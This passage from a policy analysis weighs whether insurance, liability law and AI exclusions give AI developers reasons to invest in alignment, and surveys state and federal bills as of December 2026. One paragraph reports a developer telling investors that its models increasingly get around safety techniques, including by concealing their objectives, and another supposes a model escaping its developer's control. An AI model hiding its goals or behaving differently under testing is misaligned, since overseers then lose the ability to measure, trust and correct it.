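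- Insurers judged each customer's security mostly from long questionnaires, which missed technical details such as how a company had set up its encryption. Better security therefore did little to lower a company's premium. Insurers that wanted to inspect more closely risked losing customers to less demanding rivals.
- Insurers didn't know which precautions worked, partly because their lawyers sometimes didn't want a customer's safeguards recorded.
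- One failure at a large software or cloud company could hit thousands of customers at once, so insurers limited how much cover they sold.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could help make self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent, safer. For most other AI risks, they expect insurers to help companies avoid liability without making the systems safer.

Trout agrees that this can happen but disputes how much it proves. He points out that every new risk starts without data, and that AI is easier to test than nuclear reactors were because testers can cheaply attack a working model to see how it fails. He also thinks cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have largely agreed on a few precautions to require, such as multi-factor authentication.

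More broadly, he argues that developers' incentives are so poor that even mediocre insurers could improve them. Most of the reasons he gives for why firms take too little care apply to developers, including the race for customers and founders' overconfidence. A bad accident at one developer would also damage the reputation of all the others, so each has a reason to let its rivals pay for precautions. Insurers aren't in that race, and they have to hold capital against rare losses.

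A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other reactor owners then pressed the two to settle. AI companies that insured each other might face the same temptation.

Whether insurers could help depends on the kind of alignment work. For reliability, Trout has the stronger argument, since an insurer can run thousands of test tasks and count the mistakes. Trout and colleagues want to price policies using test scores instead of claims records, because the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months and past claims go out of date just as fast.

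On loss of control, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument. Tests are a reliable guide only if the model behaves during them as it will later. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". An insurer would struggle to measure alignment if even the developer, with full access to the model, is losing that ability. Trout partly concedes this when he says that AI will involve fewer scheming adversaries than cybercrime, at least if AI systems aren't themselves scheming against their creators.

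The two sides disagree less about the largest risks than they seem to. Trout and colleagues consider loss of control, biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure to be beyond ordinary insurance, and call for new institutions to cover them. The insurance Trout hopes for doesn't exist yet, so the exclusions wouldn't remove it. If he is right, their main harm would be to make such insurance less likely to develop. On Schwarcz and Wolff's view, that harm would be small too.

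### Investors, and the race with rivals

Investors could push developers to do more alignment work if losing insurance made the shares look riskier. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, one of the firm's analysts regards a rogue model as a real investment risk, which would hurt shareholders through lawsuits and tighter regulation. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) called the prospect of warning investors about the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor".

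Anthropic gave investors that warning, along with another that insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophe, and then made the largest share sale on record. Missing insurance didn't keep investors away, though they may have paid less because of the danger, since nobody can observe what they would have paid without it. A $300 million policy equals about 0.02% of the company's market value, so losing one to an exclusion would be hard to notice in the share price.

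Competition probably affects alignment work much more than insurance does. Anthropic told investors that it may delay or restrict a model for more testing and that this could hurt its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can do much of the work of improving their successors.

The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. If delaying a model by a month cost it only 5% of one month's revenue, it would lose $280 million. Counting only cash, that is more than twice what the 0.1-point cut in the risk of a $16 trillion disaster is worth to the company in a year. It is also about 900 times what losing the $300 million policy adds in the NotPetya example. If the company also counted its share value, the cut would be worth the delay. Whether managers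 delay may therefore depend on whether they count only the cash the company would lose in a disaster or its share value as well.

Insurance could slow the AI race only if developers had far more cover than they can buy. In theory, a developer that trained larger models or served more customers would pay a higher premium, and exclusions would remove this restraint. But if insurers charged $15 million a year for the $300 million policy, the premium would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue.

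### Small developers

Small developers could lose large customers, which would matter more than losing the cover itself. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a condition of selling to large businesses. If a customer notices that a small developer's policy excludes AI and asks for separate cover, the developer has to find a specialist insurer, prove that it can pay for losses itself, or give up the contract.

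Something similar happened to oil drillers in Texas, where many small firms left or sold their leases when the state required a guarantee. If small AI developers also left, more of the work would pass to companies with billions to lose. Trout expects the largest companies to use captives instead of outside insurers, as Google and Microsoft already do, while smaller competitors go without cover or pay heavily for it.

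Having fewer independent developers might also reduce the chance of a terrible mistake, but this is a weak argument for exclusions. A developer that would close because it lost a $25 million policy probably can't afford to train the most powerful models, so its departure would do little to prevent the worst disasters. Trout's example of such a mistake is a founder who sincerely believes he has solved alignment, ignores the few outsiders who can see his work, and releases a dangerous system.

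If customers don't ask for proof of AI cover, small developers can operate uninsured, like the companies that handled hazardous substances without pollution insurance after 1986. Larger companies could then hand them risky work, such as running agents with access to customers' bank accounts. There is evidence that companies in other industries did this, but none yet that AI companies are doing it because of insurance.

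### What has changed in 2026?

State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026, according to CSIS, and more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year. These figures show that insurers can withdraw cover. CSIS forecasts that this will slow the use of AI, but it doesn't estimate any effect on alignment work. Many policies won't come up for renewal with the new clauses until late 2026 or 2027, so an effect is unlikely to be visible yet.

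Developers' behaviour did change during the year, but probably for reasons other than insurance. In October Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down unless its whole industry did. A month later Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). A company mainly worried about its insurance would have had little reason to do this, since even a short delay could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, while the exclusion in the NotPetya example is worth $0.3 million a year.

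## Which rules could make up for missing AI cover?

The most promising proposals would make developers clearly liable for harm to outsiders and require them to satisfy an insurer before operating. Restoring the cover that exclusions removed would do much less, because the largest developers had too little of it to affect their decisions. American laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) have so far relied on published safety plans, incident reports and audits instead.

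### Making developers buy cover

Trout proposes a law that would require each of the few developers of the most advanced models to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons, the failure of critical infrastructure or damage from the widespread use of AI agents. They would need a high financial strength rating, and a captive insurer that covers only its parent company would not count.

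He compares this with a broader law that would make many developers and deployers buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects insurers to sell such policies, exclude catastrophes if the law lets them, and mostly wait for claims before working out what the risk costs. The largest companies would use their captive insurers. Insurers would also add AI exclusions to ordinary policies faster, so that they could sell AI cover separately.

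The supply of insurance is a problem for the narrow law. Trout, who talked to insurers, thinks a few would sell a policy of a few hundred million dollars at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of its limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

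Insurance alone would slightly weaken a developer's incentive to prevent disasters. Cutting the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 million a year to an uninsured developer that can pay the full damages, but $8 million to one with a $2 billion policy at a fixed premium. A premium discount that matched the lower risk would only restore the missing $2 million. Any larger effect would have to come from the insurer's power to refuse cover, because a developer that needs a policy to operate would spend far more than $10 million to keep it.

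That power helps only if the insurer knows what to ask for, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt. Trout replies that a government agency would face the same difficulty, and that raising premiums with a developer's size would at least discourage reckless growth. This reply works better for misuse than for loss of control, since a developer could run a dangerous model internally, and the insurer could not measure that risk by counting customers.

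Trout's employer would probably gain more from the broad law he argues against, which would create far more customers for AI insurance.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Because ordinary insurers are unlikely to sell $2 billion of cover, Trout wants developers to form a mutual, as reactor owners did. If developers don't form one, the state could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the market won't cover. He expects the pool to charge more, which would give developers a reason to cooperate.

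A mutual could pay for research that no member would fund alone, such as the $2 billion-a-year programme on loss of control. Members could also lend it engineers who understand the models better than an insurer's staff would.

Trout warns that antitrust law would stop a mutual from arbitrarily excluding a developer, because the McCarran-Ferguson exemption doesn't cover boycotts. The mutual could probably refuse a developer that won't take the precautions required of every member, since the Supreme Court in 1993 distinguished bargaining over insurance terms from a boycott. A rejected start-up could still argue that its rivals had written the standards to keep it out. An agreement among members to delay training new models would be riskier, because a court might see it as an ordinary pact between competitors rather than as insurance.

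Members would also have a conflict of interest. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's precautions with industry practice. A mutual that insures the whole industry could save money by keeping industry standards low, since better research would raise them for every member. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which members pay for the harm they cause even if their precautions match industry practice.

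Five members paying $200 million a year each could make up one $2 billion loss in two years, ignoring expenses. A single fault that caused a loss that size at all five would cost $10 billion. Trout and colleagues suggest raising some of the money from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some economists hope the bonds' price would show how dangerous investors think a developer is, but Trout and colleagues note that investors know far less than the developer does.

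Established developers would gain most commercially. They would pay less than in a compulsory pool and help write the rules for newcomers.

### Putting the government behind the insurers

Trout and colleagues, who include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that private insurance pay first and that the government cover losses beyond its limits, as a backstop like the one for nuclear power. In return, the government could demand security measures and charge premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

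Public money for victims subsidises risk if it replaces the developer's money, but not if it arrives only after the developer's money has run out. Suppose a developer has $131 billion, and its safety work cuts the yearly chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only cash, that work is worth $131 million a year to the developer. If Congress capped the developer's liability at $20 billion, the work would be worth only $20 million a year. If the government instead paid victims only after the developer had spent everything it had, the work would still be worth $131 million.

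Trout thinks a high enough cap on liability would do little harm, because developers stop adding precautions once potential damages pass some level. He also argues that the government already insures developers for free, since nobody would believe a promise never to rescue an important industry. An explicit scheme would at least let the government charge them. But Trout and colleagues call the government backstop for terrorism insurance simply a subsidy, and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. A similar scheme for AI would benefit developers and insurers most, and taxpayers would bear the largest losses.

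### Changing who is liable

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted two model bills for states. The first would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if victims couldn't prove a defect. Trout also favours strict liability for catastrophes, because insurers could then focus on the technology instead of legal arguments. He points out that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after laws in the 1910s made employers liable, although factories changed in many other ways over those years.

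Even under strict liability, victims would have to show that the model caused the harm. If strict liability let them prove the developer responsible one time in five instead of one in ten, the alignment work in the cyberattack example would be worth $2 million a year to the developer instead of $1 million. Like any liability rule, strict liability would have the least effect when the developer has little money or the disaster is enormous.

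One response is to make the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer can't. If the small developer with $30 million caused a $10 billion disaster, its rivals would owe $9.97 billion. They would have a strong reason to watch small competitors and to drive them out of business.

Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston Law Center, who contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, wants courts to use punitive damages to charge developers for near misses. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $5 million of damage, and a jury decides that the same behaviour had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The jury could add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of that disaster, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still can. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that no insurer or company could afford.

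However, the jury would have to guess the probability. The Supreme Court has said that courts should rarely uphold punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages, and this award would be twenty times them. Punitive damages also make liability harder to insure, so Weil's proposal could worsen the shortage of cover that the other proposals try to fix.

Deployers' exposure depends partly on who else is liable. Trout and colleagues discuss making catastrophic liability exclusive, so that victims could sue only one party and insurers could concentrate their limited capacity on that party. For defective products, the institute's second bill would instead treat the developer as the manufacturer but also let victims collect from distributors and deployers. According to the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, could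 make a deployer liable in place of an insolvent developer. A deployer whose policy excludes AI would then pay for the developer's mistakes itself.

Both model bills would void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto other businesses. The Institute for Law & AI would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, except liability for harm to third parties. That would suit large customers with lawyers, such as banks, better than small ones, such as a hardware shop on a cheap subscription.

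Stricter liability would create more work for claimants' lawyers. Developers would benefit from the opposite approach, which grants immunity in exchange for measures such as audits and disclosure. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares this approach with two others. The Institute for Law & AI objects that under such immunity, even compulsory insurance would no longer reflect risk.

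### Helping insurers see the risk

Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, as American securities rules do for cyberattacks, and to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA operates for aviation. Insurers would also pool their claims data. Trout also recommends exercises in which insurers work through imagined disasters, because he thinks they price uncertain risks fairly well once they have thought of them.

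Cyber insurance gives Trout some support. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. He blames their much worse results in 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which few had foreseen. He acknowledges that part of the good record comes from exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. The record is therefore weaker evidence of how well insurers would price a disaster they had to cover.

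Incident reports would make alignment work more profitable only if an insurer, customer or court acted on them, and companies that fear lawsuits may report as little as they can. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to next year's models. Insurers, brokers and risk-modelling firms would gain commercially from the data, and staff from several of them contributed to the report.

### Refusing the exclusions

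State regulators could refuse AI exclusions or require insurers to offer AI cover, as Congress did for terrorism. So far, regulators have allowed most of the exclusions.

Refusal would keep the hardware shop insured and give the customer with the broken hip someone to collect from. But it would also weaken the pressure customers put on developers, since businesses with silent cover have little reason to pay extra for a safer model. Insurers could respond by raising every policyholder's premium or leaving the state. Requiring them to offer AI cover separately would preserve more of the pressure, because each business would see a price for the risk, but an insurer could comply by setting a price no one would pay.

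Trout and colleagues recommend almost the reverse. They want regulators to set a date by which insurers must end silent AI cover, and they want insurers to cover AI explicitly while excluding losses they can't yet insure, such as the failure of a model that thousands of customers share. That would make premiums reflect AI risk more accurately and relieve insurers of risks they have never charged for.

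### The law in December 2026

The state laws in the table mainly require disclosure or audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explain.

| Law or bill | Status | Main duty or change | Link to insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days | Reports could help insurers set prices |
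| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Reports could help insurers set prices |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Underwriters could use the audits |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it | Liability without fault for defective products, including AI software | Raises demand for cover but doesn't require it |
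| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Federal safety standards, and liability for some harm to third parties | Would raise demand for cover |

California's SB 53 creates little new liability for insurers to price. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps penalties at $1 million and doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm. In November 2026 the state published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

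The SAFE AI Act would go further. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This clause seems to fit a model that deletes a stranger's data on its own initiative. It fits less well when a model writes malware at an attacker's request, because the model has done what its user intended. If courts read the clause that way, it would increase developers' incentive to research loss of control, where their incentives are weakest, more than their incentive to build safeguards against misuse.

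The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, in mid-2028 at the earliest. Its sponsors would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Other members of Congress are also working on liability, including Representative Lori Trahan, whose CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

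A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed that version, the law could cancel the Illinois audits before any insurer had read an audit report.
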